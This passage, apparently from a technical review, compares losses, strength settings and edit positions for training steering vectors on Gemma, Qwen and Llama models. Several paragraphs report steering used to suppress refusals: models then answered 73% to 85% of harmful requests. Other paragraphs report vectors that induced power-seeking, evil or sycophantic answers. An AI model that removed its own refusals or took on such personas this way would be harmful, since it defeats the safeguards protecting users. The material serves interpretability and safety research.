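For BiPO, the current vector has raised the log-likelihood of the bridge response by 50 and lowered that of the plain one by 14, so $\Delta = 64$, $\beta\Delta = 6.4$ and the loss is nearly zero. The gradient on each log-likelihood is about 300 times smaller than it was at the start. But the plain response is still far more probable, with a log-likelihood of −64 against −120, so the steered model would still write an ordinary recipe. The usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients, so training doesn't stop, but this pair contributes almost nothing to the updates compared with pairs that have a smaller $\Delta$.

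For RePS, $\beta^+ = -50 + 170 = 120$, so $\Delta^+ = 120 \times (-1.2) + 0.8 = -143.2$. At this value, $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$ is almost equal to $-\Delta^+$, and the gradient stays at full size. The loss weights the bridge response's log-likelihood by $120/100 = 1.2$ and the plain response's by $1/80$, a ratio of 96. So in this example, the adding term of RePS is close to a language-modelling loss with a small penalty on the plain response.

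The last column shows another weakness of comparing two responses. The bad vector lowers the log-probability of the bridge response by 20 and that of the plain response by 60. BiPO's loss still falls from 0.693 to 0.018, because the plain response drops further, while the other two losses rise.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, provide a way to describe this. They split the probability of each response into *utility*, the chance of a valid answer at all, and *preference*, the chance that a valid answer shows the concept:

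$$p_v(y^c \mid x) = P(\text{valid}) \cdot P(\text{concept}), \qquad p_v(y \mid x) = P(\text{valid}) \cdot \big(1 - P(\text{concept})\big).$$

Dividing the probability of one example text by that of the other cancels utility, so a loss that depends only on this ratio is unaffected by utility, while the language-modelling loss rewards both utility and a higher ratio. Separating the two this way is crude because it treats the two example texts as the only valid answers.

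Xu and colleagues trained vectors, LoRA and changes to a single weight matrix, each with the language-modelling loss and with RePS. Both losses left a trade-off between preference and utility: preference rose with strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell on either side. They propose SPLIT, a loss that rewards preference while protecting utility, and report better overall results with it.

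### Matching activations in later layers

Training can also account for how an edit affects later layers without scoring any response. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this with **LinEAS**. Like Linear-AcT, LinEAS gives each number in an activation its own slope and offset, but it trains them for all layers together, whereas Linear-AcT fits one layer at a time.

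To reduce toxicity, the researchers run toxic sentences through the edited model and non-toxic sentences through the original one. For each number $j$ in each layer $\ell$, they sort the $n$ values from each group and compare them by rank:

$$C = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tilde a_{\ell j i} - \tilde b_{\ell j i}\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde a$ are the sorted values from the edited model and $\tilde b$ those from the original. This is the sum of squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distances, which measure how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. If one number takes the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on toxic sentences and 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6 on non-toxic ones, each sorted pair differs by 0.1, which contributes 0.01. The loss needs no paired texts or example responses, only two sets of sentences.

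The sum runs over all layers, so an edit at layer 5 increases the loss if it disturbs layer 20. An optional penalty pushes the slopes towards 1 and the offsets towards 0, so that most activations stay unchanged.

Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, and it cut Gemma-2-2B's toxicity by a factor of 5.5. On that model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, LinEAS matched or beat LoRA trained by reinforcement learning, even though LoRA's reward came from the same classifier that scored the test. On DeepSeek-7B, LinEAS and Linear-AcT achieved similar results. The researchers chose the best type of layer for each method, normalisation outputs for LinEAS and attention outputs for Linear-AcT, so some of the difference between the two may come from where they were applied.

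*OPIUM* (2026) merges two existing vectors by training a new one to match the activations they cause at a later layer. The loss compares the new vector with the first vector on one set of prompts and with the second vector on another. The new vector keeps the first vector's length. Neither LinEAS nor OPIUM appears in the main comparison of losses, so we can't tell from their scores whether matching activations works better than training on responses.

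### Three losses and three function classes

Wu and colleagues tested each of the three response losses with each of three function classes (a vector, LoRA and LoReFT) and scored the results on AxBench's concepts. The vector acts on every token at one layer. LoRA and LoReFT have rank 4 and act at four layers, and LoReFT edits only the first five and last five prompt tokens. For Gemma-2, each column covers 500 concepts. For Gemma-3, both columns use the same 100 concepts, and the vector acts at layer 22 of the 12B model and layer 24 of the 27B model.

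| Function class and loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
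| LoRA, language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
| LoReFT, language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

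Within each model size, Wu and colleagues gave every pairing of loss and function class the same number of tuning runs, 72 for Gemma-2 and 168 for Gemma-3. They skipped BiPO on Gemma-3 because it had done badly on the smaller models.

Scores from the two model families aren't directly comparable. Gemma-3 could write up to 768 tokens per answer and Gemma-2 only 128, and longer limits generally raised prompting scores. The Gemma-3 methods also used improved training examples. The vector's rise from 0.892 to 1.269 therefore isn't due only to model size.

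### Comparing the losses

RePS beat the language-modelling loss in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions used LoReFT, one at layer 10 of the 2B model and the other on the 12B model. A steering vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.217 when trained with BiPO, 0.788 with language modelling and 0.892 with RePS. On Gemma-3, RePS's lead shrank to between 0.007 and 0.041 for vectors and LoRA. These small leads are weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues used one random seed for the main results and scores in their repeated tuning runs differed by up to 0.05. On the 27B model, RePS raised LoReFT's score by 0.307, but LoReFT scored poorly with both objectives.

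The language-modelling vector's score of 0.788 is surprising because AxBench's supervised steering vector scored 0.024 with the same loss, function class and layer. AxBench trained its vector at a fixed strength and chose settings by how well the vector detected concepts. Wu and colleagues drew a random strength during training and chose settings by how well the vector steered. Together, these changes raised the score by 0.764, about seven times as much as switching to RePS did. Comparing losses can therefore mislead if one of them is tested with a better training procedure.

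Wu and colleagues trained BiPO at a strength of 1 but used random strengths for the other two losses, typically from 2 to 20 for vectors on Gemma-2. They say they chose BiPO's strengths to improve its performance, but the difference means their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

BiPO did work in its original setting, where Cao and colleagues used it to train vectors for personas and safety behaviours at one layer of Llama-2-7B. Adding a BiPO vector made the model answer 73% of malicious questions, while two vectors taken from activation differences left the rate at 0%. Adding the power-seeking vector raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 4, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 1.20. Four persona vectors changed knowledge-test accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. However, Cao and colleagues ran that test only at strengths of 1 and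 −1, and their clearest example of a power-seeking answer used a strength of 2.

The difference between the two sets of results fits the worked example. Steering a model toward a power-seeking answer about becoming president requires a change of attitude, but getting it to write a bread recipe about a bridge requires text that the original model would almost never write. BiPO's gradient shrinks once the steered model has moved some distance from the original, which may be far enough for the first task but not the second. Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but nobody has tested it by changing only the reference term.

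BiPO also shows that training on the output isn't enough by itself for good steering. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, its vector scored 0.217, below the 0.322 that AxBench reported for the difference of means.

### Why might RePS beat language modelling?

The scores of RePS and language modelling may be close because the adding term of RePS resembles a heavily weighted language-modelling loss when the target response is improbable. This explanation is simpler than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that preference losses suit chat models because developers already use human preferences to train them. Their suggestion would also predict that BiPO, another preference loss, beats language modelling, but BiPO lost every comparison.

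Their analysis of the vectors supports this. For the same concept, RePS and language-modelling vectors pointed in similar directions (they had high cosine similarity) and promoted similar tokens. At very high strength, the RePS vector for positive sentiment produced fragments of joyful sentences, while the language-modelling vector produced strings of commas and repeated words. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that RePS learns directions for whole sequences rather than single words. However, the judge's fluency ratings fell similarly for both, and Wu and colleagues call for a deeper explanation of why RePS works.

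The losses also use different amounts of data. Both use 72 bridge responses, but RePS also uses a plain response to each of the same instructions. Some of its lead may come from those extra responses.

Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a related preference loss, which beat language modelling on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. For vectors that act on every token, its lead ranged from 0.093 to 0.149 when they chose the vector's strength after training, but from 0.033 to 0.065 when they trained strength and direction together. This suggests that part of the advantage depends on how a method sets strength.

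The preference loss also tended to do more damage when the vector acted on every token. On a short version of the MMLU knowledge test, Gemma-2-9B scored 74.0% without steering, 54.2% with the language-modelling vector and 41.3% with the preference vector, even though the preference vector had the higher AxBench score.

### Comparing the function classes

With RePS on Gemma-3-27B, the vector scored 1.269, LoRA 0.982 and LoReFT 0.436. The order reverses on Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, where LoReFT scored 0.805, LoRA 0.793 and the vector 0.606.

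This change isn't due to model size alone. For each Gemma-2 model, LoRA and LoReFT use the same four layers in both columns, while the vector is applied at the layer in the column heading. On the 9B model, the vector's score fell from 0.892 at layer 20 to 0.624 at layer 31. LoReFT stayed at about 0.76, which suggests that the concepts in the layer 31 column were not much harder overall. The vector ranks first on the 9B model at layer 20 and last at layer 31, so ranking function classes by either column alone would be misleading.

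Training is a more likely reason that LoReFT lost on Gemma-3 than its expressive power or the positions it edits, since 72 examples may not be enough to set its extra parameters well. A lack of expressive power can't explain the result, because LoReFT's formula can add a fixed vector at the positions it edits. Those positions exclude the response, but Bao and colleagues got good results on Qwen2.5-32B with vectors that edit only a few prompt tokens.

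Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve LoRA and LoReFT. Their appendix strengthens that caveat:

- They tuned on only three concepts. They picked these by training RePS vectors on ten candidates and keeping the three whose scores best tracked the average, which may favour RePS and vectors.
- For vectors on Gemma-3, the search included seven layers. For LoRA and LoReFT, the layers were fixed, and the search grid listed for these methods has just 24 combinations, despite the stated budget of 168 runs.
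- A note says that they excluded LoReFT on the 27B model from benchmarking, because reasonable performance would take an impractical number of tuning runs. The main results nevertheless include its scores of 0.129 and 0.436.

The two LoReFT scores on Gemma-3-27B therefore show that the method is hard to train on this budget, but they don't measure how well it could steer. LoRA scored about 0.29 lower than the vector. That gap is more informative, but it may also reflect incomplete tuning. The grid does show that, with 72 examples and a limited search, a single trained vector was the best activation or weight edit on the larger models.

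### Do different objectives act through the same parts of the model?

Two vectors that point in different directions can still work the same way if later layers respond to something they share. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this on refusal. For each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, they made three vectors: a difference of means, one trained with the language-modelling loss, and one trained with only the adding half of RePS. They also modified $\beta^+$, which becomes 1 for the Llama vector, so their preference loss differs from the one in the grid.

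All three vectors steered about equally well. Subtracting them made Gemma answer 80%, 84% and 80% of harmful requests, respectively, and Llama 85%, 83% and 81%. On this task, training a vector on the output gave no clear gain over computing one by subtraction.

To find which parts of the model carried the steering effect, Cheng and colleagues treated the model as a network of attention and feed-forward blocks, with edges connecting each block's output to the blocks that receive it. They estimated how much each edge contributed to the difference between the steered and unsteered outputs. They then looked for a small set of edges, called a *circuit*, that could reproduce at least 85% of the steering effect while every other edge kept its unsteered values. For the difference of means, about 10% of the edges were enough on Gemma and 11% on Llama.

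For any two of the three vectors, roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit also belonged to the larger one. The circuit found for one vector also preserved most of another vector's effect, while a random circuit twice as large preserved less than 10%. Yet the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means the same direction.

Cheng and colleagues found that they could set the least important entries of each vector to zero, about 85% of them on Gemma and 96% on Llama, and keep most of the effect. The remaining entries overlapped across the three vectors more than chance would predict. The vectors seem to share a small set of entries that matter for refusal and to differ mainly in the rest, which helps to reconcile the results above.

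Steering with a refusal vector works mostly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, rather than which tokens they read. An attention head computes scores, which determine which earlier tokens it reads, and values, which determine what information it takes from them. When the same study steered Gemma, Llama and Qwen3-8B with the difference of means, freezing all the scores at their unsteered levels reduced steering performance by only 8.8% on average. Freezing the values reduced it by 64%.

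For refusal, vectors from different objectives act through largely the same parts of the model, but the experiment's design made this overlap more likely. To get compliant responses to harmful requests, Cheng and colleagues steered the model with the difference of means, then trained the other two vectors on those responses. They also applied all three vectors at the layer where the difference of means worked best. Refusal is also unusually easy to steer, and they did not test other concepts. The result doesn't establish that BiPO, language-modelling and RePS vectors for the Golden Gate Bridge would share a circuit, or explain why these three objectives score so differently on AxBench.

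## How much do strength and position decide the result?

A badly chosen strength can affect the score more than the choice of loss. Bao and colleagues trained ordinary steering vectors on Qwen2.5-32B. With training strengths from 20 to 200, the vectors scored 0.947 with RePS and 0.798 with the language-modelling loss. With strengths from 60 to 600, they scored about 0.555 and 0.406. Testing RePS only in the higher range and language modelling only in the lower one would therefore make RePS look like the worse loss. The low scores come from tuning runs, which may have covered fewer concepts, but the drop between ranges is far larger than the difference between the losses.

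### Searching for the strength after training

AxBench trained its supervised steering vector at a strength of 1 and searched for a better strength afterwards. The search covers 14 strengths and ten instructions, so each new concept requires generating 140 answers and having a judge rate them.

The search is also noisy, because it uses only five instructions to choose the strength. Bao and colleagues retrained RePS vectors for Gemma-2-9B and randomly split the ten instructions into five for choosing the strength and five for scoring it. Over ten such splits, the score averaged 0.877 and ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. When they used all ten instructions for both steps, the score rose to 1.022, which is too optimistic because the best of 14 noisy averages is partly luck. The increase of 0.145 is larger than RePS's published lead of 0.104 over language modelling on this model, so two papers that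 choose strengths differently can reach opposite conclusions about which loss is better.

### Sampling strengths during training

In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues draw a new strength for each training step. For Gemma-2, they draw it from the even numbers between 2 and 20. They chose this range so that the vector's length times the strength roughly matches the typical length of an activation. After training, they still search over 14 strengths from 2 to 50.

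Sampling the strength changes how training proceeds. The possible edits stay the same, because any strength times a vector is another vector. The usual optimisers, Adam and its variant AdamW, rescale gradients so that each number in the vector moves by roughly the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of 0.04, one step changes each number in the edit by about 0.04 at strength 1 and 0.4 at strength 10. At strength 1, training can end before the edit is large enough to affect the text.

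Bao and colleagues note that vectors trained at a strength of 1 usually work best at about that strength, yet still steer badly, so their length is not the only problem. A later search over strengths can lengthen such a vector but can't correct its direction. Wu and colleagues also found that scores varied much less between tuning runs when they sampled strengths during training.

### Training strength and direction together

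Bao and colleagues avoid searching for the strength $\alpha$ by training it alongside the direction $v$. The difficulty is choosing two learning rates that let both parameters learn without making the edit explode. They derive a rule for setting these rates by analyzing what happens as the model's width $n$, the number of entries in an activation, grows.

The edit is $z = \alpha v$. If one training step changes the strength by $\Delta\alpha$ and the direction by $\Delta v$, the edit changes by

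$$\Delta z = \Delta\alpha\, v + \alpha\,\Delta v + \Delta\alpha\,\Delta v.$$

The argument then has four steps:

1. In a well-designed model, the entries of an activation stay about the same size as $n$ grows. The entries of $z$ should do the same, or the edit would vanish or swamp the activation. Each of the three terms in $\Delta z$ should also keep its size, so that both parameters contribute to learning.
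2. Adam makes each update about as large as its learning rate, so the last term has size $\eta_\alpha \eta_v$, where $\eta_\alpha$ and $\eta_v$ are the two learning rates. Their product must therefore stay constant. If one rises with width, the other must fall in proportion.
3. The first two terms also keep their size if the starting values of $\alpha$ and $v$ grow no faster with width than their learning rates.
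4. A common way to initialise $v$ gives it random entries of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\eta_v$ follows the same scaling, both $\eta_\alpha$ and the starting value of $\alpha$ should grow as $\sqrt{n}$.

Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, whose square root is 48. The entries of $v$ start at about 0.02, and $\alpha$ starts at 48 times a constant. In a model four times as wide, the entries would start at about 0.01 and $\alpha$ at 96 times the constant, while $\eta_v$ would be half as large and $\eta_\alpha$ twice as large.

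The argument gives no values for the constants, so Bao and colleagues find them with a grid search for each model and layer. Their final settings don't follow the predicted growth. For vectors trained with the language-modelling loss and applied to every token, they chose $\eta_\alpha = 1.0$ on Gemma-2-2B but 0.1 on the two wider models. The models differ in more than width, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests the rule can't replace tuning.

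The table compares the three procedures on AxBench. All the vectors use the language-modelling loss and act on every token at one layer.

| How the strength is set | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 in training, then searched | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Sampled in training, then searched | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Trained with the direction | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |

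Three papers report scores of 0.072, 0.663 and 0.736 on Gemma-2-2B for the same function class with the same loss. AxBench's tuning for detection probably accounts for part of the difference between 0.072 and 0.663.

Joint training adds much less, between 0.033 and 0.121. With a preference loss, it added 0.013 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.035 on Qwen2.5-32B but lost 0.006 on Gemma-2-9B. Most of the Gemma differences are smaller than the variation from splitting the instructions differently.

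The stronger argument for joint training is that it needs no search for each concept. Bao and colleagues estimate that joint training takes up to 768 extra tuning runs, and that the searches it avoids make up for these after about 55 vectors. The estimate assumes that a tuning run takes no more compute than testing one strength. But a tuning run includes training a vector, so the true number of vectors could be much higher.

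### Editing only a few prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues also trained *prompt-only steering vectors* (PrOSV), which act only on a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt and affect the response through attention.

The search for the best positions used ten concepts per model, with prompts averaging 13 to 21 tokens. Each cell in the table gives the best overall score, followed by the best concept rating.

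| Edited tokens | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, prompt and response | 0.65, 0.97 | 0.86, 1.17 | 0.93, 1.27 |
| Every prompt token | 0.54, 1.12 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.88, 1.58 |
| First 4 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.97 |
| Last 4 | 0.69, 0.83 | 0.77, 1.03 | 1.08, 1.24 |
| First 1 and last 1 | 0.67, 0.79 | 0.91, 1.12 | 1.10, 1.24 |
| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.92, 1.14 | 1.16, 1.33 |
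| First 4 and last 4 | 0.69, 0.85 | 0.89, 1.09 | 1.13, 1.30 |

Editing the whole prompt gave the highest concept ratings on all three models, even though the vector was not applied to the response, but it also gave low overall scores. For example, applying a Golden Gate Bridge vector to every word of a request for a bread recipe can make the model write a lot about the bridge while obscuring the request. The first few tokens mostly mark the chat format, so editing them leaves the request intact but affects the answer less. Editing the first two and last two prompt tokens gave the best overall score on every model.

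Bao and colleagues picked the two numbers in each cell separately from all their training settings, so they can belong to different vectors. Picking the best setting on only ten concepts also inflates the scores, but their larger test used settings chosen on three development concepts. It covered 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen, and both kinds of vector trained strength and direction together:

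| Vector and loss | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, language modelling | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Four prompt tokens, language modelling | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Every token, preference | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Four prompt tokens, preference | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

The prompt-only vector scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.019 to 0.038 on Gemma and by 0.120 and 0.130 on Qwen. With the preference loss on Qwen, it also scored 0.042 above prompting, but scores varied so much between the 100 concepts that this lead is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. With the language-modelling loss on Gemma-2-2B, the ten concepts on which the prompt-only vector did worst were all about code or mathematics, such as end-of-comment markers.

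These results also help separate the effect of LoReFT's richer function from that of its position. With the same kind of loss and the same concepts, a plain vector on four prompt tokens scores higher than three of LoReFT's four Gemma-2 results in the RePS paper and 0.010 lower than the fourth. The comparison is not exact, because LoReFT also edits more tokens and layers, but its richer function brought no visible advantage. Bao and colleagues found that even a version of LoReFT limited to one dimension could overfit the 72 training examples on Gemma-2-2B.

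An existing vector can't simply be applied to the prompt alone. Bao and colleagues report that the best directions differ for the two positions. The prompt-only vectors have lengths of 10 to 40, while most of the others are shorter than 10. Editing fewer tokens saves almost no computation, because adding a vector takes only about 0.00003% of the computation for a token in a model such as Llama-2-7B.

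### What steering every token costs

Bao and colleagues then gave the models a small arithmetic test while steering them towards each of 50 concepts. Each prompt contained five worked examples and was about 1,000 tokens long. The table gives accuracy, followed by the overall steering score on the same answers.

| Method and loss | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
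| Prompting | 61.0%, 1.03 | 88.6%, 1.33 | 93.4%, 1.47 |
| Every token, language modelling | 10.7%, 0.66 | 8.6%, 0.64 | 6.6%, 0.75 |
| Four prompt tokens, language modelling | 50.5%, 0.36 | 68.4%, 0.49 | 78.2%, 1.04 |
| Every token, preference | 5.6%, 0.70 | 4.2%, 0.75 | 6.9%, 0.90 |
| Four prompt tokens, preference | 50.3%, 0.39 | 66.8%, 0.58 | 79.2%, 1.08 |

The position of the edit affected arithmetic far more than the choice of loss did. With the language-modelling loss, Gemma-2-9B's arithmetic score fell from 93.0% to 8.6% when the vector acted on every token, but only to 68.4% when it acted on four prompt tokens.

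On the Gemma models, though, the prompt-only vectors also steered less. On the 9B model, the prompt-only vector scored 0.49, compared with 0.64 for the every-token vector. The same prompt-only vector scored 0.859 on short prompts. Four edited tokens have less influence among a thousand, and an answer that never mentions the bridge is more likely to get the sum right, so weaker steering may explain some of the accuracy the prompt-only vectors kept. On Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vectors did better than the every-token vectors on both measures, which is much stronger evidence for editing only the prompt. Prompting beat both kinds of vector on both measures for all three models.

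The damage also depended on the task. On the short MMLU test, Gemma-2-9B scored 55.4% with the prompt-only vector trained with language modelling, hardly better than the 54.2% with the every-token vector. The task probably matters because arithmetic requires many correct tokens in a row, so an edit at each of them has more chances to cause a mistake.

Every-token vectors have one clear advantage, which is robustness to requests that forbid the concept. When Bao and colleagues rewrote the user's requests this way, these vectors at full strength expressed the concept best, and prompting did worst. Reducing their strength to 80% or 50% did not remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Prompt-only vectors balanced the two better.

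### When are two edits equally strong?

To compare two directions fairly, researchers often give them the same length. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equalising something else can change the result of the comparison. A *code* is the list of feature values that an SAE assigns to an activation. Even with a fixed dictionary of directions, several codes can reconstruct the same activation well. The study compares the code from the SAE's encoder with one refitted by least squares.

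The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. For a fixed group of features, Zhang and colleagues subtract one sentence's values from the other's, turn the difference into a vector for each token, and add it to the activations. They then check whether the model switches between "is" and "are". To compare the two codes, they rescale the edit from the refitted code to match the encoder's edit in one of three ways:

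- the same total length over all edited tokens
- the same length at each edited token
- the same effect on the model's output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the edit moves the next-token probabilities from their original values $p_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\alpha) = \sum_t p_0(t)\log\frac{p_0(t)}{p_\alpha(t)},$$

where $p_\alpha$ are the probabilities under the edit at strength $\alpha$, and the sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary.

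On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's edit switched the verb 175 times. With total length matched, the refitted code's edit missed 11 of those switches and added one on another input. With KL matched, it switched the verb on the same 175 inputs. The average gap between the two edits' effects on the log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities was 0.181 with total length matched and 0.021 with KL matched. The choice of code therefore appears to matter more when total length is matched than when KL is matched.

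No control was best in every test. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching edit length at each token left the smallest gap, 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching KL and 0.085 for matching total length. But matching length at each token can still leave a large gap. Zhang and colleagues constructed codes whose edits had the same length as the encoder's at every token but pointed less in the encoder's direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the average gap was 0.752, and matching KL reduced it to 0.028 on the 478 of 504 inputs where a match was possible.

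Matching KL makes agreement easier because the probabilities it equalises include those of the two verbs being tested. It also requires the model's output on each test input, so it can be used to diagnose a difference between edits but not to set a strength in advance. When Zhang and colleagues used other inputs to choose one multiplier for Gemma-2-9B, the average gap fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, and the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs. The study covers two grammatical choices and a single next token, so its numbers don't apply to steering whole answers.

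### The choice of layer

The strongest single-layer vectors in the AxBench comparisons did worse at the later of the two layers. The RePS vector's score fell by about a fifth on Gemma-2-2B, and the difference-of-means vector's score fell by about half on Gemma-2-9B. Harder concepts probably don't explain the drop, because prompting did about as well on the concept sets used for the later layers.

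Tuning may explain part of the drop for trained vectors. For Gemma-2, Wu and colleagues searched for training settings at layers 7, 9 and 10 of the smaller model and layers 16, 20 and 24 of the larger one, then reused the best settings at other layers. They also used the same range of strengths at every layer, but activation vectors grow longer with depth, so the same edit is relatively weaker in later layers. Tuning can't explain why the difference-of-means score halved, because that method has no training settings and AxBench scaled strengths separately for each vector.

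Wu and colleagues trained vectors at several layers of Gemma-3 and found that steering scores differed drastically between layers. The layers they chose for the 12B and 27B models are both somewhat before the middle. Bao and colleagues used the middle layer of Qwen2.5-32B because earlier work favoured middle layers, and did not test others. This evidence supports trying middle layers first when adding a concept, but it comes from few models and from tuning on only three concepts. It also suggests that SteerScope may underrate single-layer vectors on Gemma-2-2B, because the benchmark edits a late layer of that model.

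### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To isolate one choice, such as the loss, researchers need to keep the layer, the edited tokens and the training procedure for strength the same. To choose between finished methods, they should let each one use its own best layer, tokens and strength, found with the same search budget. They should also choose strengths on the same number of instructions for each method and score the results on instructions that weren't used to choose them.

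The side effects of two edits should be compared at the same concept rating, because users care about how well the answer expresses the concept. Equal values of $\alpha$ or equal lengths don't ensure equal ratings. The test prompts should also be as long as those the method will be used on. For the arithmetic test on Gemma-2-9B, this would mean weakening the every-token vector until its answers expressed the concept only as often as those from the prompt-only vector, and then comparing accuracy. Bao and colleagues weakened the every-token vectors but measured how well they steered only on requests that forbade the concept, so we don't know how much of the gap between 8.6% and 68.4% would remain in such a comparison.

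## Does it help if the edit changes with the context?

Editing only a few prompt tokens is one way to limit the damage a vector does when it acts on every token. Another is to keep editing the response but let each token's activation determine the edit. Methods that do this often have more parameters, act at more layers or learn from more concepts, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that varying the edit helped.

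### Why one vector can fail

One problem is that many tokens need no edit, such as the oven temperature in a bread recipe that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how unevenly a prompt acts. They instructed Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic and recorded its answers. They then ran the model on each answer twice, with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations at every token:

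$$d_i = h_i^{\text{prompt}} - h_i.$$

At layer 16, the length of $d_i$ varied greatly within a single answer, whereas a fixed vector would give every $d_i$ the same length. The length was largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery.

A concept may also be represented differently in different contexts. Suppose a model's activations average (0, 0) on travel texts without the bridge and (2, 0) on travel texts with it, while they average (0, 4) on engineering texts without the bridge and (0, 6) on engineering texts with it. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, the difference of means is (1, 1), which is wrong for both. Adding it moves the average travel text to (1, 1), which matches neither group of bridge texts.

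*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong et al., 2026) argues that real activations have this kind of structure. It shows that k-means groups the activations of similar prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B into several clusters. But k-means splits any data into as many clusters as the user requests, so the clusters alone are weak evidence. It would be more convincing if a separate shift for each cluster steered better.

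### A strength for each token

The simplest remedy keeps one direction and varies its strength. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, *prompt steering replacement* (PSR), uses

$$\Phi(h) = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b).$$

Training sets the direction $z$ and the gate $\lambda$, which has weights $w$ and an intercept $b$. The user still chooses the overall strength $\alpha$.

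In the two-number model, suppose $z = (2, 0)$, $\alpha = 1$ and the gate is $\max(0, h_2 - 0.5)$. The activation (1, 1.5) has a gate value of 1 and moves to (3, 1.5). The activation (1.5, 0.6) has a gate value of 0.1 and moves to (1.7, 0.6). The activation (2, 0.3) has a gate value of 0 and doesn't move.

Adding a gate to a steering vector expands the function class only a little. Without the cut-off at zero, the edit would be a rank-one LoReFT edit. The cut-off lets the edit leave some tokens unchanged, which an affine edit generally can't do. On Gemma-2-2B, a gated vector at one layer has 4,609 parameters, about twice as many as a plain vector.

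Other methods set the strength by a rule. One rule chooses the amount added so that every activation has the same component along the vector. Heyman and Vandeputte object that this makes the concept equally strong at every token, while a prompt affects some tokens more than others. They reran an older method that sets each activation's component to the average over positive examples. On formatting instructions for Gemma-2-9B, it reached 30.8% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for a PSR edit at the same layers. The older method takes its direction from a difference of means, while PSR trains its own, so the gate doesn't account for the whole gap.

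### Two ways to learn from a prompt

Training PSR requires pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for the concept. In the tests on personas and formatting, the model under study answers the prompt that asks for it, and the researchers discard most answers that lack the concept or make little sense. PSR therefore learns mostly from answers where the prompt worked, so it could steer more reliably than the prompt itself.

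The **matching loss** compares activations. The model reads the same answer with the steering prompt and with the PSR edit, and training minimises the mean squared difference:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{m \ge l} \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\hat h_i^{(m)} - h_i^{(m),\,\text{prompt}}\big\|^2.$$

Here $\hat h$ are the activations under the edit, $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the number of entries in an activation, and the sum runs from the edited layer $l$ to the last layer. If PSR acts at every layer, the sum covers all of them and training fits all the edits jointly.

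The **likelihood loss** is the language-modelling loss from earlier, which puts no constraint on the activations.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested both losses on three character traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They varied $\alpha$ until the answers were as coherent as those of a prompted model, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait. The matching loss did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered three models, fixed and gated vectors, and edits at one layer or all layers.

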